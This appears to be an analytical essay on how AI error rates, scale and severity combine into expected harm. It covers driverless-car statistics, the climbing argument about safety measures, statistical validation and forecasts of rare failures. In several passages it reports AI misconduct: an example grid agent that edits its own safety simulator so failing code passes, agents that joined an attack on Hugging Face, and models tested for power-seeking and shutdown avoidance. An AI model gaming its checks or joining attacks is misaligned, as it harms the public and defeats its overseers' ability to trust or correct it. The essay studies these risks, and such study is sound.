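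Waymo's safety record doesn't show a rapidly falling error rate. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers at 170 million miles and still 82% fewer at 271 million, so the number of injury crashes involving its cars has probably risen roughly in line with mileage. Both figures are averages over all miles driven so far, so they would be slow to show a recent improvement. Total harm can still fall when Waymo's cars replace average drivers, who crash more often.

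All of those figures come from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

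This comparison required a lot of judgment. Companies report even minor scrapes by their driverless cars, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 22% of the 736 from all companies. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, rightly objects that the data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than the data on human drivers, but the difference in crash rates is large. Waymo had 64 driverless crashes in the final count, and human drivers would have had about 200. The researchers would have to have wrongly discarded almost 140 Waymo crashes for the two rates to be equal.

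The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. An estimate of the change in total harm should compare Waymo with whoever would otherwise have driven. Waymo's advantage is larger than the average suggests if the passenger would have driven home drunk, and smaller if the alternative was a sober professional driver. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

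Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder, which could explain part of Waymo's advantage in injuries. The results also exclude motorway driving, and Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths. Streetsblog USA adds that crash statistics leave out other hazards, such as cars that block emergency vehicles or illegally pass school buses.

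There is strong evidence that Waymo reduces crashes on the streets where it operates, but the size of the reduction is less certain, and the result may not carry over to other conditions. *Rise of the machines*, the institute's full study, limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined.

### Error rates and the growth of AI use in 2026

The growth of AI use varies widely with the measure. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 800 million to 1.2 billion in a year, a factor of 1.5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. The company had planned for tenfold growth.

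Suppose the error probability falls eightfold in a year, the rate implied by a four-month doubling of METR's time horizons. The table also includes the slower and faster estimates from the same source. Each entry is the factor by which total errors would change after a year.

| Growth in use | p falls 3.6-fold | p falls 8-fold | p falls 17-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (ChatGPT's weekly users) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
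| 10-fold (Anthropic's plan) | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 80-fold (Anthropic's annualised rate) | 22 | 10 | 4.7 |

If p falls eightfold, total errors drop by about 80% when use grows as fast as ChatGPT's user numbers, but rise tenfold when it grows at Anthropic's annualised rate. If p fell by a factor of only 1.3, errors would still rise by about 15% at ChatGPT's growth rate.

None of these combinations is a forecast. The eightfold figure comes mainly from software tasks and holds only if users don't respond by assigning longer tasks. An annualised rate of 80-fold means use roughly tripled in one quarter, and few companies could keep that up for a year. Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come from customers who switched from other AI companies, which adds nothing to total AI use. The number of weekly users, on the other hand, understates growth in use if each person asks for more or runs agents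 that produce thousands of outputs on their own.

More importantly, neither growth figure measures the number of high-stakes decisions, which is N in Naito's argument. A hospital could estimate its own G by counting the decisions it gives to AI each year, and its F by checking a random sample of those decisions against what later happened to the patients.

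## Do more capable systems fail more severely?

The calculations so far have mostly held severity, L, constant. But L depends on what a system can do and what people allow it to do, and both tend to grow as the system improves. A mistake by a programming tool that only suggests changes may waste an hour of its user's time, while the same mistake could cost millions if an agent edits a bank's live records without approval.

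Suppose a better model cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, and its owner therefore lets it act without approval, which raises the average loss per error from $1,000 to $50,000. The expected loss per decision rises from $10 to $50, even though the model makes a tenth as many errors. If S is the factor by which severity changes over a year, the earlier formula for growth in use (G) and the fall in p (F) becomes:

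this year's expected loss = last year's expected loss × G × S / F

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains that the arguments developers can make for a system's safety also change as it becomes more powerful. Developers of a weak system can argue that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. Once a system is powerful enough to cause one, they have to show that their controls would stop it, or that it will behave well despite being able to do harm.

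More capable systems don't have to fail more severely. The owner decides how much authority to give a system, and a more capable one may detect its mistakes sooner or keep backups that make them easier to undo.

Errors can also be most likely when they do the most harm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee used illustrative numbers to simulate customer-service agents that come under attack in 3% of sessions. During an attack, harmful actions become more likely, harder to reverse and wider in their effects. Multiplying the separate averages of these factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. L therefore has to be the average over the errors that actually occur, not over all the situations in which one might occur.

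### The climber who is bound to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, conclude from the rising severity of failures that safety work may make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

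This simple version assumes certainty throughout. A more careful version allows for luck, such as spikes or pillows on the ground, and has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur at some point. The three philosophers suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
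3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Together these premises imply that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to decide which premise to reject. They don't extend it to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because those measures don't make the next failure much more dangerous.

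Suppose, for example, that an AI system could do 1 unit of damage this year and that this amount grows by 20% a year.

| Chance of failure each year | Average wait | Expected damage at first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 1.25 units |
| 25% | 4 years | 2.5 units |
| 20% | 5 years | 5 units |

Halving the yearly risk doubles the expected damage. If the yearly risk is one in six or lower, the expected damage is infinite, because the potential damage grows at least as fast as the chance of having avoided failure shrinks.

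The argument applies only to safety measures that let the climb continue. Persuading the climber to come down would also be a safety measure, but it doesn't satisfy the third premise. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible policy responses.

### Looking beyond the first fall

Some replies accept that the first failure will be worse but deny that it is all that matters. One is that a serious failure teaches more than a minor one, as a broken ankle might teach a climber caution. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb end worse, they make each later climb end worse too. This answer is incomplete because it assumes that the climber is as certain to fall on the next climb as before. But learning can also support Cappelen and colleagues' argument. Airlines learned from crashes that killed hundreds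 of people, not millions, and safety measures that prevent all small failures also prevent people from learning from them.

Another version is that AI's benefits outweigh even the final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, because a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

The best of these replies uses the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, in that order. We can save only the village. If we do, the first attack will be much bigger because it will hit the town, but we will still have saved 2,000 lives. So minimising the size of the first disaster is the wrong goal. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for the example, but reply that in reality an early disaster might prompt people to prevent the later ones, and that apparent safety might attract money and bring the final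 disaster sooner. Both are possible, but this response replaces a general argument against safety measures with an empirical question about each one.

One objection to the second premise is that mitigation can limit the damage from a failure, as a net under the climber makes a high fall less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues reply that repairing damage takes far more precision than causing it, and that deaths can't be reversed. They add that mitigation can change when failures happen. If damage rises steeply with time, making some failures earlier and others later raises the expected damage, because the later failures add more damage than the earlier ones avoid. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, since they make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. Many real safeguards are like the handles, such as a spending limit on an AI agent,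 which reduces the damage however capable the agent becomes.

### Does the failure have to come?

The first premise depends on how risk changes over time. Suppose a catastrophe is irreversible, so it can happen only once, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the chance that it happens in each year if it hasn't happened before. Then:

chance of no catastrophe in n years = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

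| Yearly risk | Total risk over 10 years | Over 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| 1%, then halves every year | Just under 2% | Just under 2% | Just under 2% |

If the annual risk stays constant, catastrophe is certain in the long run, however small the risk is. In the last row, catastrophe probably never happens, even though every year carries some risk, because the total probability can't exceed 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which adds up to 2%.

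There is some chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever if the yearly risks have a finite sum and no single year's risk is 100%. If the sum is infinite, that chance is zero. In the middle row, the risk approaches zero but the sum is still infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. Catastrophe is therefore certain in the long run, but the chance that it has happened wouldn't reach 50% for about 10³⁰ years.

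When risks are small, the yearly risk of catastrophe is roughly the number of decisions that could cause one multiplied by the chance that each does. If the number of decisions doubles every year, the chance per decision must fall to a quarter of the previous year's level for the yearly risk to halve.

Cappelen and colleagues give the name Optimism to the view that safety can improve fast enough, and offer three reasons to doubt it:

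- **Bottlenecks.** Every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules or devices, which can only be so reliable.
- **The perfection barrier.** Safety requires precision and damage doesn't. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.
- **Fluctuations.** If people use AI to improve safety, the same capabilities can also cause harm. Even if safety is usually ahead, a temporary reversal could be disastrous.

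These are reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't establish that the yearly risks have an infinite sum. Even if each safeguard has a limit, combining them can reduce the risk further. Three independent safeguards that each miss 1% of failures would together miss one in a million, though a shared weakness would make them much less effective. The perfection barrier also conflicts with Karpathy's experience that each tenfold reduction in errors takes about the same amount of work. Temporary reversals make disaster certain only if their risks don't shrink fast enough.

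In the earlier example, suppose safety measures cut the yearly risk from 50% to 25% and then halve it every year. The chance of ever failing is then about 42%, and the expected damage is about 0.5 units, compared with 1.25 if the risk stays at 50%. Safety work reduces the expected damage here because it keeps lowering the yearly risk instead of only delaying failure.

Rising severity makes the condition stricter, because the expected loss stays finite only if the yearly products of risk and damage also have a finite sum. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year while the potential damage triples, the total risk stays below 2%, but each year adds about 1.5 times as much to the expected loss as the year before. The climbing argument therefore raises a valid concern about safety measures that improve more slowly than the capabilities they make it possible to deploy.

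### Competence in pursuing the wrong goal

The climbing argument doesn't depend on what causes the failure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines failures caused by a system succeeding at a badly specified goal. It considers objectives that score outcomes instead of actions. These are useful because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they leave the system free to choose its methods.

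One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the shutdown limits. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent would be safer, because nobody would accept its changes to the code.

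In the formal model, the designer gives the agent a fixed score that only approximates what people want. The agent knows its environment and picks the plan with the highest expected score. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is an agent that knows nothing, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does little harm. The lower baseline is a superintelligent agent that maximises an arbitrary score, which might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

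Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that the score must contain to avoid catastrophe. When safe outcomes are very rare, it is roughly:

bits of information = t × b / a

Here t is the safety threshold, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome, and b is the number of bits it takes to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance of being one that a capable agent could bring about if it tried, and a is the highest of these chances. It matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to specify many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. If t is 0.5, b is one terabyte and a is one in a million, the score must contain about 500,000 terabytes of information.

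The result depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes only about 20 bits. With the same values of t and a, the designer then needs about 10 million bits, or roughly a megabyte.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human preferences aren't like that, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the task remains just as hard. But their argument assumes the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible for the agent to achieve. A group as broad as "the grid keeps working normally" would almost always include something the agent could achieve, which would make *a* close to 1 and remove most of the difficulty.

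The model also fixes the score before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the danger applies to systems that developers train, freeze and then release, as with most current AI models. They suggest updating the score continually with human feedback. They also prove that limiting capability can help. Under mild conditions, an agent that optimizes even a barely informative score can get better results than an agent with no information, as long as it stays close enough to a safe starting policy.

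Averaging several attempts reduces random errors but not failures of this kind, because every attempt has the same wrong objective. A majority vote among copies of the grid agent would pick the same plan. A more capable agent also finds more extreme ways to satisfy a wrong objective. The grid agent's measured error rate might even fall, because it passes all the tests, while p in the expected-loss formula rises. A better objective would remove the error, so it isn't irreducible, but capability alone won't remove it.

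### Judging risk and causing harm

Even an agent with the right objective might misjudge the consequences of a powerful action. In an online discussion of AI risk, two people disagreed about whether agents will learn to judge risk before they can do serious damage. One thought that an agent might become able to build a more capable successor or carry out major biological engineering while still overconfident about its plans. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that the first such agents will be much worse than humans at learning from mistakes. The other replied that general overconfidence is easy to notice and correct, so a highly capable agent should learn after making the same mistake several times. He found it more plausible that agents would make poor predictions in areas with little data.

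This reply is persuasive for ordinary tasks. For example, an agent can compare its predictions with thousands of known medical results and correct its bias. But there is little data on irreversible disasters, because an agent can't make the same fatal mistake several times. Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service results aren't reassuring either, since most agents couldn't predict their own failures. Neither side had measurements of how fast judgment improves relative to the power to cause harm.

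### When the average says little

Rare disasters also make L hard to estimate. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose every error costs at least $1,000, and the share of errors that cost more than x dollars is 1,000/x.

| Loss from one error | Share of errors | Amount added to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 90% | $2,303 |
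| $10,000 to $100,000 | 9% | $2,303 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 0.9% | $2,303 |
| Each further tenfold range | A tenth of the previous range | $2,303 |

Losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of loss sizes adds the same amount to the average loss. If losses have no upper limit, this average is infinite and p × N × L has no meaningful value.

Real losses have a limit, but the average loss a company records can still be misleading. If no error can cost more than $1 billion, the true average is about $15,000, and more than half of that comes from the one error in a thousand that costs over $1 million. A company that has recorded 100 errors has only about a 10% chance of having seen one that large, so its recorded average will probably be far too low. Testing has the same weakness. Clymer and colleagues warn of inputs that are too rare to turn up in testing but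 common enough to cause a catastrophe in use.

How severe failures appear also depends on the measure used. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, 99% of sessions without safeguards lost less than about $17,000, but the worst 1% lost about $166,000 on average. A manager who looked only at the first figure could approve a system with an unacceptable risk of disaster. Because the simulation's parameters were invented, it can't show whether losses from real AI systems follow this pattern.

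### Copies that fail together

After a failure, people usually look for the cause and fix it, which makes later failures less likely. If an irreversible failure destroys one company, others can still learn from it. People can learn this way only if failures come one at a time.

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the same model, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one that year and almost no chance of more than five. If all failures have the same cause, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 copies fail together. The average is one failure a year in both cases. But the shared failure comes without the early warning that independent failures give, and it may do more than 1,000 times as much harm as a single failure because no working systems remain to take over.

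Nagaraj and Lee estimated how much money an operator would have to set aside per agent to cover recoverable losses in 99% of cases. The estimate was $2,245 for a single agent. It fell to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, because losses averaged out across them, but only to $782 with 256 agents that shared a model. Using different models helps, but Nagaraj and Lee note that agents that defer to one another can still fail together.

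According to METR, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a July 2026 security evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So many agents would not have joined the same attack through independent accidents. The model they shared may not be the only cause, because the agents had also communicated.

### Asking for help

An agent can't safely learn which actions are irreversible by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, where one leads permanently to heaven and the other permanently to hell. Without further information, no method can reliably choose the right one. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error.

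Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a mentor, such as a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot. The agent acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. It also occasionally asks at random so that it keeps learning. When it asks, the mentor shows what they would do.

They prove that, as the period grows longer, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero. The total extra risk of catastrophe over the whole period, compared with following the mentor's advice at every step, also approaches zero. An agent can therefore start with no knowledge and become self-sufficient without an ever-growing risk of disaster beyond the mentor's own.

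The proof assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. It also assumes that the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are, which no current method can do. The agent must also observe everything relevant about its situation and know a limited set of strategies that includes the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent inherits the mentor's risks.

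The amount of help can also be enormous. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of requests over T decisions grows roughly in line with:

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

Ignoring constant factors, the agent would make about 32,000 requests over one million decisions if n is 1, but about 530,000 if n is 10. Describing a real situation may take thousands of numbers, in which case the agent would ask almost every time. Plaut and colleagues say their method isn't ready for practical use, but they expect that giving the agent data in advance could greatly reduce the number of requests.

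For Naito's argument, the result is only partly good news. The share of decisions that need human help falls, but the number of requests for help still grows. Even if n is 1, sixteen times as many decisions would require about eight times as many requests, and continued growth would eventually exceed any fixed human capacity.

### Making the worst action impossible

Nagaraj and Lee rely on prevention instead. They adapt a formula banks use for bad loans, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads. An operator can have people review actions, make actions easier to reverse, or make the most dangerous ones impossible. For example, a bank might give an agent no way to make irreversible transfers.

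They prove that only prevention reduces the loss from irreversible actions, and that no amount of review or reversibility can replace it. But this follows almost directly from their assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action. That assumption fits an action that takes effect immediately, but not a transfer that needs a second person's approval or one that the bank holds for a day.

Their own simulation, which doesn't make this assumption, gives a better reason for prevention. In it, review reduced the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to about 0.066% per session, but no further. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 catastrophes annually. Removing the agent's ability to take the catastrophic action would prevent all of them, regardless of the number of sessions or how often the agent erred.

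Prevention works only against dangers someone has identified, and blocking an action also removes any benefit it would have brought. A bank whose AI agents can't make irrevocable transfers needs people or simpler software to make them. Nagaraj and Lee also expect companies to invest too little in prevention when their systems depend on one another, because each company pays the full cost of its own safeguards but receives only part of the benefit.

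## How low must the error rate be, and can anyone show it?

Before letting an AI system act alone, its operator has to decide how often it may err and then show that it errs less often than that. Once someone has settled how much harm is tolerable, calculating the acceptable error rate is simple arithmetic. Showing that the system stays below that rate is much harder, because confirming that a failure is very rare takes an enormous number of trials.

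### What other industries demand

Aviation regulators set limits according to the worst harm a failure could do. European and American guidance for large aircraft gives these average rates:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as the death of a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
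| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours.

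IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate scales for systems that rarely have to act and systems that work continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures each time a rarely used system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
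| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Neither standard demands a rate of zero, so an error probability that never reaches zero doesn't by itself rule out a high-stakes use.

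### From tolerable harm to a tolerable error rate

Rearranging the expected-loss formula gives the highest acceptable p:

tolerable p = tolerable loss per period / (N × L)

Suppose a service renews 10 million prescriptions a year, one wrong renewal in 100 kills the patient, and the public will accept at most one death a year from these errors. The error rate p can then be at most 1 / (10 million × 0.01), or one in 100,000. If the service grows tenfold and the public still accepts only one death a year, p has to fall to one in a million.

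Naito uses a similar example to argue that society judges high-stakes systems by the number of disasters rather than the rate. In the example, AI brings a drug regulator a hundred times as many applications and cuts its error rate tenfold, so the regulator approves ten harmful drugs a year instead of one. But a hundred times as many applications should also bring many more useful drugs, so a fixed limit on the number of disasters is a harsh standard. The amount of harm that is tolerable also depends on how often people would have made mistakes in the same cases.

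Whether an error rate is low enough depends on whether it is measured per decision or per hour. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) imagines an AI system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically in one decision per billion. It would fail every 11.6 days on average. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To meet it, the system could fail in only one of every 3.6 quadrillion decisions.

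### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n × p reaches 3. With 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only failure rates above 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
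| Above 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Above 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the test has to be more than half as long again.

For a machine that must fail less than once in a billion hours, the test would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. Ten thousand units running day and night would need 34 years.

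A language model can answer millions of test cases quickly, but someone has to judge the answers. If a doctor needs five minutes for each case, three million cases take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. The cases also have to resemble those the system will handle in use, and a thousand rewordings of one case don't count as a thousand independent trials.

### Software and driverless cars

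Two papers from 1993 showed that this problem is hard to avoid for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method could confirm the failure rates that aviation demands. Separate teams can write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but this works well only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing this independence takes as much testing as the voting was meant to save.

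Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. By the same formula, its chance of running for a billion hours is about one in a million. Evidence about how carefully a team wrote the program helps, but they thought it could not raise confidence that far.

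Aviation regulators assess software by how it was developed rather than by a measured failure rate. Developers of the most critical programs must follow a strict process, which includes tracing the code back to written requirements and testing its logic in detail. A neural network is difficult to certify this way because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a written requirement.

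Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

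Waymo had driven almost that far by June 2026, with a much larger fleet, and still considered its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths. It has a strong case on injuries because injuries are far more common than deaths. A practical way around the rule of three is to measure the frequent, milder failures and infer something about the severe ones. The inference fails if the worst accidents have different causes from the mild ones.

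### What an update does to the count

Waymo changed its software several times over those miles, so it is unclear how well the record from the early ones applies to the current cars. A clean record is evidence about the version of a system that produced it, and retraining a model can change its answer to any question, including ones it used to get right.

Some of the evidence from testing an old version still applies to a new one if the system makes simple decisions that engineers can compare. Any error by the new version is either one the old version also made or a changed decision, so reviewers need to check only the changed decisions. Suppose an old prescription system has completed three million trials without an error, and a new version decides differently in 1% of cases. If reviewers check 30,000 changed decisions and find no errors, that would show that the update adds at most about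 one error per million cases. The comparison is much less useful for free text, where almost every answer changes a little.

A change in use can invalidate the count even when the model stays the same. Three million clean renewals for stable adults are weak evidence of the error rate for children, or for adults who have learned which answers get them the drug they want.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

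The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing. A language model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone asks a thousand times, because it samples its answers at random. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

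The researchers estimate this probability for each query in a test and convert it to a score with a logarithmic formula. They then fit a straight line showing how the score rises as queries get rarer, using only the ten highest scores because the worst queries pose the most danger. They extend the line to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

An invented example shows what this looks like in practice:

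| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

The measured chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes it will keep falling by a third at each step. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures, yet the forecast is for failures at 100,000 queries.

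Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but some were so far off that the average miss was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

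They also varied the instructions that set up a model for different jobs, and forecast how often it would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

They also found that total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because small chances of harm add up over many queries.

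The extrapolation depends on the line staying straight. With only ten scores, a lucky sample can mislead, and the sample may not include the kind of query that causes the worst failures. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets at most a thousand times as large as the sample, whereas deployed models answer billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but in practice attackers change their approach when a request fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

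Harmful answers are also harder to detect in medicine. The researchers could detect them by looking for particular words or sentences, but no keyword identifies a prescription that is wrong for a particular patient.

### When the safety calculation may be wrong

A company might skip the trials and calculate a tiny risk from a theory of how its system fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number deserves little trust. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

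P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would probably turn out to have been flawed.

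The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety analysis for a particle collider in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the annual risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived.

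*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. At that size the number no longer matters, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physics behind it is wrong.

If the argument behind a moderate risk estimate is flawed, the true risk could as easily be lower as higher. But when the estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower.

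Suppose a company calculates that its prescribing system makes a dangerous error once in 100 million cases, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong, perhaps because the test patients were unusually healthy. If it is wrong, the true rate is one in 10,000.

| | Calculated rate | Rate after allowing for a flawed calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1 million |
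| Ten times better | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 million |
| Current system, with a second independent argument | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 50 million |

Making the system ten times better hardly changes the justified estimate of its failure rate, because nearly all of that estimate comes from doubt about the calculation. This doubt sets a floor on the failure rate the company can justify claiming, but the actual rate may be as low as one in a billion, or even zero.

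The last row shows how to lower this floor. If a second argument also has a 1% chance of being wrong, but for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 times. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combines arguments in this way. Physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

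The company can also test its calculation by using the system. If the calculation is wrong, 100,000 prescriptions should produce about ten dangerous errors, which will reveal the mistake as long as someone notices them. Nobody can learn this way about a failure that is irreversible and affects everyone at once.

### Does the tolerable error rate shrink to zero?

Yao combines these worries into an argument that AI can't be made safe. As a system becomes more capable, it can do more damage, so society tolerates a smaller chance of catastrophe. Its behaviour also becomes more complex, which makes it harder to verify. Eventually no one can check whether the system is as safe as it needs to be.

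The first half is right that the tolerable p falls as severity rises, and each tenfold fall makes a statistical test ten times as long. But under Yao's theorem, the tolerable error rate also approaches zero. That doesn't follow from the assumption that tolerance keeps falling, because it could fall for ever and stay above one in a billion. The proof fills this gap by assuming that the possible damage can grow without limit. Real damage has a limit, and an owner can lower it by giving the system less authority.

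Yao proves that checking a system's safety on every possible input is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every combination of its variables. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such formulas. The result concerns the hardest systems to check, and engineers can choose a design that is easier to check.

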